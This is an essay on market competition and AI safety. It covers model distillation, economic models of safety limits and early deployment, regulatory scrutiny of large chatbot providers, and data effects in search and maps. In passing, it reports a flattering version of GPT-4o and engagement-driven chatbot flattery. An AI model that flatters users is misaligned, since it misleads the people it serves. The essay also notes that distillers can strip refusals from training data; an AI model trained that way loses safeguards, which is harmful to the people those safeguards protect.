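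Synthetic data are a poor substitute here unless engineers already know which hazards to create. Abbott and Marar cite a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about rare cases first.

A leader's advantage in safety could therefore outlast its advantage in everyday quality. If two products seem to work equally well, customers might choose the cheaper one, even if only the more expensive one has learned to handle rare dangers. The leader would then lose market share despite having the safer product. This weakens the sceptics' claim about data, but it doesn't show that market share will spread careful practices.

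### Copying a model through its answers

An AI company can also get around a leading rival's data advantage through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The company sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets much of the benefit of the leader's training without collecting the original data. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale.

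*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes a market with one incumbent and one entrant. The entrant pays the incumbent's normal price for each answer it collects. More answers improve the entrant's model, with diminishing returns, but the paper assumes that it can never equal the incumbent's. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and each picks the model that gives them the most value for its price, or neither.

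In one of their illustrations, the incumbent's model has quality 1 and price 0.6, while the entrant's distilled model has quality 0.5 and price 0.15. Users' concern for quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without competition, the incumbent would serve 40% of potential users. When the entrant arrives, its lower price draws away three-quarters of those customers, leaving the incumbent with the 10% of potential users who care most about quality. The entrant serves 60%.

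Sen and colleagues find that users can benefit from distillation, since the entrant offers a better model than it could otherwise afford. The incumbent usually loses, though it earns some revenue from the answers it sells to the entrant. If a regulator can detect distillation reliably, a large enough fine will stop it altogether, but then the incumbent can charge monopoly prices.

If nobody can detect distillation, the incumbent can respond by releasing a smaller version of its own model. In the illustration, a smaller model that matched the entrant's quality at a very slightly lower price would take all the entrant's customers. It would bring in about 0.09 per potential user and cost 0.01 to release. The incumbent could thus keep the market, but at a lower profit. Its sales revenue per potential user would fall from 0.24 before the entrant came to about 0.15, leaving less money for safety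 work.

Sen and colleagues represent a model's quality by a single number, so their results don't show whether safe behaviour is copied along with ability. That probably depends on the questions the entrant asks. If it collects mainly solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the answers will contain few refusals or warnings for its model to learn from. An entrant that wants a less restricted product can also delete refusals before training.

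An entrant that trains on unedited, ordinary conversations with the leader's model would probably copy some of that model's caution along with its faults. For example, anyone who had distilled the flattering version of GPT-4o would have copied the flattery.

Much of what keeps a model safe in use never appears in its answers. A company can distil the leader's model into one that refuses the same requests and still have nobody testing it before release, watching for misuse or investigating incidents. Distillation will therefore probably close the gap in ability faster than the gap in safety practice.

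### Safety norms without a lasting leader

A company that expects to lose its lead soon has less reason to invest in safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build and saves the company $4 million a year in accidents and lost business while it leads. The safeguard pays for itself if the lead lasts three years but not if it lasts two. On the other hand, when leads are short, a careless leader may lose its position before its habits become normal.

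Competition does not reliably replace a careless leader with a careful one. Hagiu and Wright's proof that the better firm wins includes only the value that customers and firms receive. An entrant that drops an expensive safeguard protecting people who are not its customers can charge less and win the market, and this result would be efficient by the model's definition.

If leads are short, lasting safety norms have to come from rules that apply to whichever firm is ahead, such as laws or the standard contracts of large buyers. A leader can still influence these rules, but it has to persuade buyers and regulators while it is ahead. If it fails without sharing its records of rare accidents, the industry may lose them.

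## The view that less cautious rivals overtake the leader

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If a leader with a data flywheel loses customers this way, those competitors also gain the customers' data.

A leader may be unable to make up for this loss, however much data it has. In the model in *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), an entrant with little data can match an incumbent with unlimited data if regulators and the public tolerate less safety from the entrant.

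### Two companies with different safety limits

In the model, each company trains a system to answer users' queries. Every query has one answer that performs best and another that is safest. If someone asks for dangerous information, say, a full answer performs best and a refusal is safest. Each kind of answer is a linear function of the query's features, and each company has to fit a single linear function as a compromise between the two.

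Each company starts with a set of unanswered queries. It labels a fraction α of them with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest ones. It then fits its function by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to limit how closely the function fits noise in the data. The performance error is the average squared difference between the company's answers and the best-performing ones. The safety error is the average squared difference between the company's answers and the safest ones.

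A company suffers reputational damage if its safety error exceeds its safety limit. The incumbent's limit, τ_I, is lower than the entrant's, τ_E, so the incumbent has to be safer. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this because some regulations demand more from companies that use a lot of computing power, and because the public is more likely to discover faults in a system that answers more queries.

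Each company chooses the mix of labels that gives it the lowest performance error within its limit. Users then pick whichever system performs better, without regard to safety as long as both companies stay within their limits. The companies cannot compete on price. To reach the market-entry threshold, the entrant must match the incumbent's performance without exceeding its own limit, τ_E.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

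With unlimited data, a company's errors depend only on its mix of labels:

performance error = (1 − α)²·L

safety error = α²·L

L measures how much the best-performing answers differ from the safest ones. Suppose L is 1 and the incumbent's limit is 0.64. The incumbent can then label at most 80% of its data for performance, since 0.8² = 0.64. This leaves it with a performance error of 0.2² = 0.04. More data will not reduce this error, because the error comes from the safety labels.

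An entrant with no safety limit labels all its data for performance. Its error follows an ordinary learning curve, N^(-ν), where N is the number of examples. Jagadeesan and colleagues set ν at 0.34, an estimate for language models. With the constants set to one, the entrant's error falls to 0.04 after about 13,000 examples. The table repeats the calculation for looser and stricter limits on the incumbent.

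| Incumbent's safety limit | Share of its labels that go to safety | Its performance error with unlimited data | Examples the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 10% | 0.01 | 760,000 |
| 0.64 | 20% | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 | 1,200 |

The exact numbers mean little, because the theorem gives the threshold only up to a constant. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the threshold is finite and that it falls as the incumbent's limit becomes stricter. The entrant can do better than the incumbent without knowing more, because the incumbent deliberately gives some less useful answers. The entrant's safety error is 1 in every row.

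### How the threshold grows with the incumbent's data

A real incumbent has a finite dataset. If the dataset is small, an entrant without a safety limit still needs about as much data as the incumbent, because the incumbent's errors come mainly from lack of data and the incumbent learns from its safety labels as well as its performance labels.

As the incumbent's dataset grows, its function starts to fit which queries happened to receive which kind of label. To prevent this, the incumbent has to penalize large coefficients more heavily, which slows its learning. The entrant's labels are all of one kind, so it keeps learning at the old rate. The threshold now grows in proportion to the incumbent's dataset size raised to the power 1/(1 + ν), which is about 0.75 when ν is 0.34. Once the incumbent has nearly all the performance its safety limit allows, the exponent drops to 0, and the threshold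 stays roughly constant however much more data the incumbent collects.

If an incumbent has 100 million examples at the stage where the exponent is 0.75, and constants are set to one, the entrant needs 100,000,000^0.75 = 1,000,000 examples, or 1% as many. If the incumbent increases its dataset sixteen-fold, the entrant has to increase its own only eight-fold.

This calculation includes only the effect of the exponent, so it understates how much data the entrant needs. The full formula has another factor, which is larger when the safety limit reduces the incumbent's performance only slightly. If about 3% of the incumbent's labels go to safety, and the correlation between the best-performing and safest answers is 0.5, that factor is about 17, and the entrant needs about 16 million examples, roughly a sixth of the incumbent's stock. The exponent of 0.75 also applies only over a limited range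 of dataset sizes.

### What happens as the two limits converge

Most entrants also face some safety limit. For this case, Jagadeesan and colleagues again assume that the incumbent has unlimited data. They define D as the difference between the two companies' performance errors if both had unlimited data and each just met its own limit. The minimum amount of data the entrant needs is then proportional to D^(-c). With ν at 0.34, c is 2.94 when the limits are far apart and rises to 3.94 or more as they converge. Halving D therefore multiplies the data the entrant needs by almost 8 when the limits are far apart and by about 15 or more when they are close. If the limits are equal, no finite amount of data is enough.

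The entrant therefore has an opportunity only because the limits differ. A regulator that holds every company to the same limit protects a careful incumbent from less careful rivals, but also lets the incumbent keep the full benefit of its data. If the regulator is stricter with the incumbent, more companies can enter the market, and they do so by committing more safety violations.

Jagadeesan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this "leads to a race to the bottom for safety". In the published version, *Safety versus performance* (2025), they write only that it may. The weaker wording fits the model better. Average safety falls as users move to the entrant's less safe product, but a race would require the incumbent to relax its own practices in response, which it cannot do in the model without damaging its reputation.

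### Where safety is most of what customers buy

The model also includes ρ, the correlation between safety and performance. When ρ is higher, the safest answer is more often close to the best-performing one, and L shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ. If the incumbent's limit stays at 0.64 and L is 1 when ρ is 0.5, the entrant needs 13,000 examples, as before. If ρ is 0.6, L falls to 0.8 and the entrant needs about 1.1 million. If ρ is 0.7, L is 0.6, so the incumbent can label all its data for performance and still meet its limit. Its caution then does not reduce its performance, and no entrant with finite data can match it.

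The model therefore predicts that a careful leader is less vulnerable to undercutting where safety is most of what customers buy. A robotaxi passenger is paying for a safe trip, so a company that trained its cars to drive less safely would be selling a worse product. But someone who wants a chatbot to write a threatening message is better served by a company with fewer limits. A higher correlation also makes undercutting less harmful, since an entrant that cares only about performance will still produce a fairly safe product.

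The correlation can vary within one product. A chatbot that gives accurate medical advice is both safer and more useful, so a careless rival gains little by neglecting accuracy. But many users like flattery, which is one reason training a chatbot for engagement can be risky. A rival could therefore undercut the leader on some safeguards but not on others.

The prediction covers only safeguards that change how the product behaves. It does not cover an extra year of road tests, which delays a robotaxi company's launch even if safe driving is what its customers want most.

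### Winning by deploying early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study this kind of delay in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026). In their model, two companies each have a technology that may be unsafe. A company can deploy at once, which shows whether its technology is safe, or spend the first period on private tests, which give a less certain answer. If the technology causes a disaster, the company pays for only part of the harm. The first company to deploy gets a larger share of the later market, which Choi and colleagues attribute partly to data feedback loops.

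Suppose that deploying early loses a company $40 million on average, after paying for accidents, but later earns it $60 million in profit from customers it takes from its rival. The company will deploy early. Its rival will do the same, because waiting would cost it $60 million. If both deploy early, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up $40 million worse off than if both had waited for the test results.

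The temptation grows with the first-mover advantage, and it is also stronger when the two technologies are similar. A company gains most from being first if its own product and its rival's both prove safe, because only then can it take customers from the rival, and similar technologies are more likely to both be safe.

Similar technology can also make companies too slow to deploy. If private tests are unreliable and one company's accident would reveal the same fault in the other's technology, each may prefer to let its rival take the risk of deploying first. Choi and colleagues find that companies tend to rush when the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low and to hold back when it is higher. When the danger is great enough, no company deploys early, with or without competition. A cautious company therefore has an advantage in waiting for a rival to go first, which the view that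 less cautious rivals overtake the leader leaves out.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, the less careful company wins despite having less data. In Choi and colleagues' model, the prospect of an early lead makes both companies less careful. A strong flywheel may therefore encourage companies to rush before any of them has a lead, even if it later lets the winner be more cautious.

### Scrutiny of large developers

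The case for undercutting assumes that the public and regulators watch leaders more closely than entrants. OpenAI's recent experience seems to support this assumption. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, calls ChatGPT the world's most popular chatbot. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of testing new models too little before release. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

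OpenAI replied that it already had protections for young users that many other AI products lack. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". An incumbent in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model would want the same thing, since equal limits remove the opportunity an entrant gets from facing looser ones.

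But a company with more users will attract more lawsuits even if nobody treats it more strictly. Suppose two chatbots each give a seriously harmful reply once in 10 million conversations. The leader has 1 billion conversations a week and produces 100 such replies, while the entrant has 10 million and produces one. If every victim sues and wins the same amount, both companies pay the same per conversation. The leader is at a disadvantage only if the entrant's rare failures go unnoticed, or if prosecutors decide that a small company is not worth pursuing. Both are plausible, since journalists can find a pattern in a hundred similar cases and a state has limited money for lawsuits.

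Character.AI, a much smaller company, has also attracted intense scrutiny. Its chatbots play characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states began to investigate the company after a 2024 lawsuit blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, the same day eight states sued OpenAI, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to consider child safety and privacy in any sale.

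Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post, puts the service at more than 20 million monthly users and links to a report that the company cited high costs and potential litigation when it filed for bankruptcy. The lawsuits may therefore have contributed to its failure, though how much is unclear. Harm to children probably draws attention to a company of almost any size, but a small company can more easily hide less shocking faults.

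In its bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to auction its platform and users' private chats on December 1. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, which covered more than 21 million US accounts. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service, but the states worried that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. A less cautious company could thus acquire deployment data without keeping the safety practices of the company that collected it.

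### Legal duties that depend on size

European law provides clearer evidence of unequal treatment. The EU's Digital Services Act can impose extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On August 31, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 2026). By January 2027, OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, mental health, elections and public security, among other things. Some US state laws on AI also apply only to large developers.

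Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI will have to commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Outsiders are therefore likely to find more faults in ChatGPT than in a similar service below the DSA's user threshold. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold, but it is uncertain how far the duties cover chats that don't search the web.

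Large services face closer scrutiny under these rules, but that scrutiny doesn't necessarily make their products perform worse. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, the incumbent loses users because its safety training produces less useful answers. An audit takes money and staff time but may not change any answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost across them, and may even gain customers if the audit reassures people. The model fits the EU duties better if an audit leads the company to restrict something users want.

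### Entrants that one accident could ruin

A small company may have strong reasons to be careful even if it escapes regulators' attention, since one accident could close it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halted its driverless service nationwide after a single serious crash in 2023. How strongly the threat of ruin deters a company depends on how much it has to lose.

Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident with $500 million of damage, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would prevent it. The safeguard would save a rich incumbent that has to pay for the damage $10 million a year on average, so the incumbent buys it. An entrant worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it only $1 million a year, and it takes the risk. Now suppose investors value the entrant at $5 billion and it would close after an accident. The safeguard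 would then save it $100 million a year on average, ten times as much as it saves the incumbent.

The threat of ruin makes highly valued entrants careful but does little to restrain poorly funded ones. Where accidents are obvious and investors have committed billions, as with robotaxis, an entrant may face a stricter effective safety limit than the incumbent, which can survive a bad year. Jagadeesan and colleagues' result does not apply in that case, because it requires the entrant's limit to be looser. Entrants are more likely to undercut the incumbent on safety in markets they can enter cheaply and leave without losing much.

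### Buyers who pay for safety

Users in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model give a company no credit for being safer than its limit requires. Real buyers sometimes do, and the model's formulas show that even mild concern for safety can protect a careful leader. If both companies have unlimited data, the incumbent in the earlier example has a performance error of 0.04 and a safety error of 0.64, while an entrant with no safety limit has a performance error of 0 and a safety error of 1. The incumbent's caution therefore reduces its safety error by 0.36 and adds only 0.04 to its performance error.

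For a customer who cares a quarter as much about safety as about performance, the incumbent's total error would be 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.20, and the entrant's would be 0.25. The incumbent's mix of labels happens to be the best possible for this customer, so a less careful rival could not win the customer over with any amount of data. It would have to compete on price or find a better method.

This protection works only if buyers can tell which product is safer, and most people who download a chatbot can't. It also doesn't protect people other than the buyer, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

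*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. If Tsoy is right, competition can raise safety among the product companies while leaving the underlying model less safe than it should be.

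*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, each of which decides how much to invest. In this setting, a weak minimum standard for only one type of company can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can make it safer.

### After the entrant has won

Jagadeesan and colleagues explain how an entrant can get into a market, but leave open whether it can survive there. Its main advantage shrinks as it grows. An online service that passes 45 million monthly users in the EU can be given the same extra duties as the leader, and its failures become frequent enough for outsiders to notice. Once both companies face the same limit, the one with more data performs better again, unless the entrant has built a comparable flywheel in the meantime.

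A less cautious company could therefore win a market and then have to become more careful to keep it. But users could also spread out across many small services instead of moving to another large one. Ten chatbots with 40 million monthly users each would all stay below the European threshold, so none would have to carry out the risk assessments that ChatGPT now faces.

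## Search and maps: how much user data improves the product

Economic models of data flywheels disagree partly because some assume that quality can rise without limit and others assume that a firm eventually learns all it can. Search engines and digital maps have used customers' data for about two decades, so they are good cases for testing which assumption is closer to the truth.

### How clicks train a search engine

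A search engine picks web pages from its index that seem to match a query, ranks them, and logs what people do next. Suppose most people who search for "python" skip the first result, about snakes, click the third, about the programming language, and don't come back. The engine can then move the third result up. If they instead come back within seconds, the page probably disappointed them. If many of them then search for "python snake", that suggests they wanted the animal, and the engine can show both kinds of page next time.

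Engines can also use clicks on one query to improve the results for another. If people who type "cheap flights Rome" and "low-cost airfare Roma" click the same pages, the engine can treat the two queries as similar. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) found that such links between queries help an engine rank results for a query it has never seen before.

Even a small engine gets plenty of clicks on common queries, so a larger rival's advantage should be greatest on rare ones. But whether a query is rare depends on the size of the engine. If one engine receives a query once a week, an engine with 16 times as many users will receive it about 16 times a week.

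In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* summarizes the evidence on how much more data Google has than Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Google receives about 90% of queries and Bing 6%, and on mobile phones the figures are 95% and 1%. Google collects as much data on queries and clicks in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. In a sample of queries examined by the plaintiffs' expert, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing.

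In a later opinion in the same case, *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) wrote that Google uses these data at every stage of search, from finding pages to ranking them. These findings show that Google has far more data than Bing, but they don't measure how much the data improve Google's results.

### Old search logs

European data protection officials recommended in 2008 that search engines keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo then raised its period to 18 months in April 2011. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) uses these changes to test whether older data improve results.

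Chiou and Tucker examined which websites British users visited straight after a search engine, because someone who goes on to another search page probably did not find what they wanted. They compared the change in such visits at the engine that had altered its policy with the change at engines that had not. None of the three policy changes had a statistically significant effect.

The estimate for Bing is fairly precise, but the one for Yahoo's cut is not. The average search site in the study received 0.85% of an engine's outgoing visits, and the margin of error for Yahoo's cut includes a rise of about a quarter in that share.

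A bigger problem is that the policies mainly removed details that linked searches to people, such as IP addresses. Yahoo could presumably still count how many people had clicked each link for a given query, and both engines kept receiving new searches from all their users. The study therefore suggests that a medium-sized engine gains little from keeping identifiable logs for more than a few months. An entrant faces a different problem because it has few searches, old or new.

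### Common and rare queries

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of data more directly, with help from Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same algorithm on the same queries with all its click data and with 11 smaller amounts, down to 0.1% of it. More than 560 people rated the top five results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine produced them. They also rated results from Google and Bing.

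For the most popular 5% of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and were by then about as good as Google's. The other 95% of queries made up 74% of searches, and Cliqz received each only about once a week. Its results for these were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

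Data may not explain all of that gap, since Google's algorithm or index could also be better at rare queries. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by a chosen percentage and rounded down, so at 50% ten clicks became five but a single click became zero. An engine with half as many users would lose about half of its single clicks, whereas this method deletes all of them, even at 90%. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much a small cut in data harms rare queries. Klein and colleagues, however, consider their results conservative because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets.

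Cliqz's browser software was already collecting anonymous records of what people searched for and clicked on at any search engine, including Google, which gave the company more data than its own engine could supply. Cliqz still had little data on rare queries, and soon after the experiment it announced that it was closing.

### Data about the person searching

A click may be more useful to a search engine that has data on the person who clicked. If someone who often looks up computer code clicks on a page about Python, that click is a good guide to what other programmers want, but not to what zookeepers want. Learning about each user could therefore help the engine learn faster what similar users want.

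Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, looked for this effect in about 80 million Yahoo searches from 32 days in 2010. They measured quality by how often a user's last click was on the top result. Among queries that started the month at 25% and went on to receive 10,000 searches, that figure rose by about 8 percentage points when the searchers had relatively long histories with Yahoo and by about 4.8 points when their histories were short.

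These numbers come from a draft, but the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023), reaches the same conclusion. Nobody assigned users to queries at random, so regular users may simply search for things that are easier to get right.

If the effect is real, Google learns more from each search than a rival whose users visit only occasionally. Yet Chiou and Tucker found no harm when Yahoo shortened the histories it kept. Perhaps a few months of history are enough, or perhaps their measure, visits to other search pages, is too crude to detect a loss in quality.

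### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated a learning curve from Bing's logs. For a year, they followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Because users' behaviour can also change for other reasons, such as a news story going stale, the estimate includes only improvements that came from a change in the top result.

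On their curve, each doubling of the number of searches adds roughly half a percentage point to the click rate. They compare this with the earlier studies:

| Growth in searches for a query | Gain in an earlier study (percentage points) | Gain on Allcott and colleagues' curve (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From 300 to 1,900 | about 2 (He and colleagues) | 1.5 |
| From 1 to 5,000 | 3 to 5 (Schaefer and Sapi) | 6.1 |

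These estimates are close, considering that they cover different engines and years. If each doubling adds half a point, a query that has been searched once needs only 15 more searches to gain two points, while one that has been searched 10,000 times needs 150,000 more. Extra data therefore soon do little for common queries, as the sceptics argue, but keep helping with rare ones, as their opponents argue.

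Overall, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. A start-up with a thousandth of Google's data would gain more, about five percentage points if the same curve applied, because it would be ten doublings behind. Cliqz's difficulties with rare queries are therefore compatible with the modest benefit predicted for Bing, which already has far more data than Cliqz had.

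### Why people stay with Google

A flywheel also requires that a better product attract more users, and this link looks weak in search. Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 US desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. When they asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. A third of those who switched kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

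For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of its search results. They rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share in this group was only 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The difference was not statistically significant, but the true effect could be as large as nine points. If reversing the rankings drives away so few people, a gain of 1.3 points in the click rate is unlikely to attract many.

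Allcott and colleagues then used the results to simulate several policies for the US desktop market, accounting for how market share affects data and how data affects quality.

| Simulated change | Google's market share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its query and click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | 87.6% |
| All users pay attention, know both engines' quality and can switch at no cost | 75.7% |
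| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |

Sharing Google's data with Bing would barely change their market shares, because it would improve Bing only slightly and most people would never find out. Google keeps about three-quarters of the market even when users are well informed, so most of its lead reflects a real preference for its product. Much of the rest of its lead comes from people who have never tried Bing and underestimate it.

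Allcott and colleagues describe the data-sharing result as speculative. Their model also omits any effect on investment, the main benefit Prüfer and Schottmüller expect from sharing. The result also concerns an established rival owned by one of the world's richest companies. The judge in the Google case did order the company to share some data, partly to take away an advantage it had gained illegally.

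### Replacing a leader's data

A smaller company that loses access to a leader's data can rebuild some of the advantage with its own data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese company whose app suggests searches as people type, combining its own suggestions with some from a leading search engine. In an experiment on more than two million users, the company removed the search engine's suggestions for a randomly chosen group.

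Over 108 days, that group clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others. The gap was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think the company's suggestions improved because it was collecting more of its own data, and they found a smaller gap for queries with more past searches. Relying on the leader had apparently slowed this improvement. The company had about 100 million monthly users, so a start-up would need much longer to collect the same amount of data.

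The leader's data may also matter less if people start looking for information in a different kind of product. By September 2025, according to Mehta, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. But Google's US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it added AI-written summaries to its results, and no rival search engine had taken market share from it.

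### Privacy and harmful results in search

Outsiders can compare how long search engines keep their logs, and for a while companies competed to look careful. Legalbrief's *Search engines start to minimise data retention* (2007) described Ask.com, Microsoft, Yahoo and Google as racing to outdo one another on privacy. When Yahoo cut its retention period to 90 days in 2008, it called this a new industry standard.

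Microsoft did not match the standard, moving only to six months, and Google did not change its policy in response. In 2011 Yahoo returned to 18 months, saying that it needed more data to personalize its services and keep up with competitors. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this a race to the bottom in *Yahoo! Data Retention*. Google and Microsoft were then keeping identifiable data for between 6 and 18 months, so Yahoo had gone from the strictest policy of the three to the top of that range.

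Yahoo, the careful company in this case, was not the market leader, and it began keeping its search logs for longer because it believed that caution was losing it business. That belief may have been wrong where search results are concerned, since Chiou and Tucker found no sign that Yahoo's results improved after the change. Fear of falling behind can evidently lead a company to weaken a safeguard even when the extra data are worth little.

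The clearest common rule for removing harmful search results came from a court. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ordered Google to remove links to old news about a Spanish man's debts, and the ruling also applied to other search engines. Google itself has spread one safety practice through Safe Browsing, its list of sites that steal passwords or install malicious software. Rival browsers such as Firefox and Safari use the list to warn their users. Google provides it free, so they don't have to build their own. There is no good evidence on whether other search engines copy Google's wider decisions about what to remove or demote.

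### How phones keep a map current

A map app measures traffic by collecting the positions of its users' phones and matching them to roads. A group of phones moving slowly along a motorway probably means congestion. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street.

No study of maps is comparable to the search experiments, but simple statistics suggest a similar learning curve. If the speeds of individual cars on a road typically differ from the average by 10 km/h, averaging readings from 25 phones gives a speed accurate to about 2 km/h, and 100 phones improve this only to 1 km/h. A company with a quarter of the leader's users can therefore report traffic on a busy road almost as well. On a quiet road where the leader gets a reading every hour, the smaller company gets one only about every four hours.

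Traffic data also go out of date within minutes. The leader can use last year's records to predict traffic on a normal Monday, but not to detect a crash that has just happened. An entrant therefore needs many people driving with its app at the same time, but it doesn't need to match the leader's whole history.

Phone locations are less useful for explaining why traffic has stopped, so apps also ask drivers to report crashes, closed roads and other hazards. Later drivers confirm the report or say that the hazard has gone. A company with a search engine can also learn about places from what people search for, a source of data that a navigation start-up lacks. Bruegel's *Search engines big data and network effects* says that 30% of mobile searches concern location, and suggests that a search company can use these queries to improve its navigation service.

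### Google's purchase of Waze

Waze, an Israeli start-up, built its map from its users' journeys and relied on drivers to report hazards and correct mistakes. By 2013 it had tens of millions of users, even though Google Maps was free and much larger. So an entrant could start its own flywheel by asking drivers for information that the incumbent wasn't collecting in the same way.

Google bought Waze in June 2013 for about $1 billion, and within months it was showing Waze users' reports in Google Maps. Britain's Office of Fair Trading cleared the deal later that year. Waze remained a separate app, but it was no longer an independent competitor, and rivals such as Apple now faced a company that had both Google's and Waze's data.

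Google Maps users probably benefited immediately from Waze's reports. Without Waze as a competitor, Google may have had less reason to improve its maps, but there is no good evidence on whether that happened. Both apps are free, so economists can't look for a price increase, and nobody knows how large Waze would have become on its own. The purchase shows that an incumbent can end the threat from a rival's new data flywheel by buying the rival.

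### Maps from customers' cars

Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, collects map data without an app of its own. Its cameras already detect lane markings, road edges and signs to help the driver. If the carmaker has agreed to take part, the system also sends a compressed description of these features to Mobileye, which combines descriptions from many journeys into a detailed map.

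The company says each car sends about 10 kilobytes of data per kilometre. At that rate, a car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year would send about 150 megabytes, far less than video of the same journeys. Some Volkswagen models use the finished map to stay in lane on roads with incomplete markings.

Car buyers seldom know who supplies the camera, so Mobileye's flywheel depends on a few contracts with carmakers. One large contract could give an entrant data from millions of cars within a few years, and Mobileye could lose data from as many if a carmaker changed supplier or decided to keep the data for itself.

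### Shared maps

OpenStreetMap shows that a map can be useful without belonging to the company with the most customers. Volunteers have built it since 2004, and anyone may use it free of charge. A company that publishes an improved version of the database generally has to release it on the same terms, which discourages firms from taking the volunteers' work and keeping the corrections to themselves.

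Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the mapping company TomTom founded the Overture Maps Foundation in 2022. It combines OpenStreetMap with data from companies and public bodies, checks the result and publishes it in a common format. Members therefore don't each have to pay for a whole base map of their own or depend on Google's.

Roads and buildings suit this arrangement because they change slowly and every member needs the same facts. Overture does not pool live traffic data or records of where individual people go. Members can still compete on both, and exchanging location records would raise serious privacy problems. Sharing therefore helps new companies offer a basic map much more than it helps them offer a live traffic service.

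A shared map can also spread safety information. If the map includes the height of a low bridge, every company that uses the map can route tall lorries around it. But a wrong height will reach the same companies, and each company still has to use the information when it plans a route.

### Hazards and privacy in navigation

The clearest attempt to set a common safety practice in navigation came from the US National Transportation Safety Board, a public agency. In 2015 a lorry driver turned onto a railway line in Oxnard, California, and a commuter train hit his vehicle. The board later recommended that Google, Apple and other navigation companies add railway crossings to their apps. The recommendation was not binding. Waze added crossing alerts in 2020. There is no good evidence that the market leader's treatment of hazards became the norm for other companies.

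The evidence on privacy is no better. Apple has long advertised that its map app uses changing random identifiers, which make it harder to link a person's trips to one another. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store people's location histories on their phones by default instead of on its own servers. This may have been a response to Apple, but Google had other reasons, including the many police requests for lists of everyone near a crime scene.

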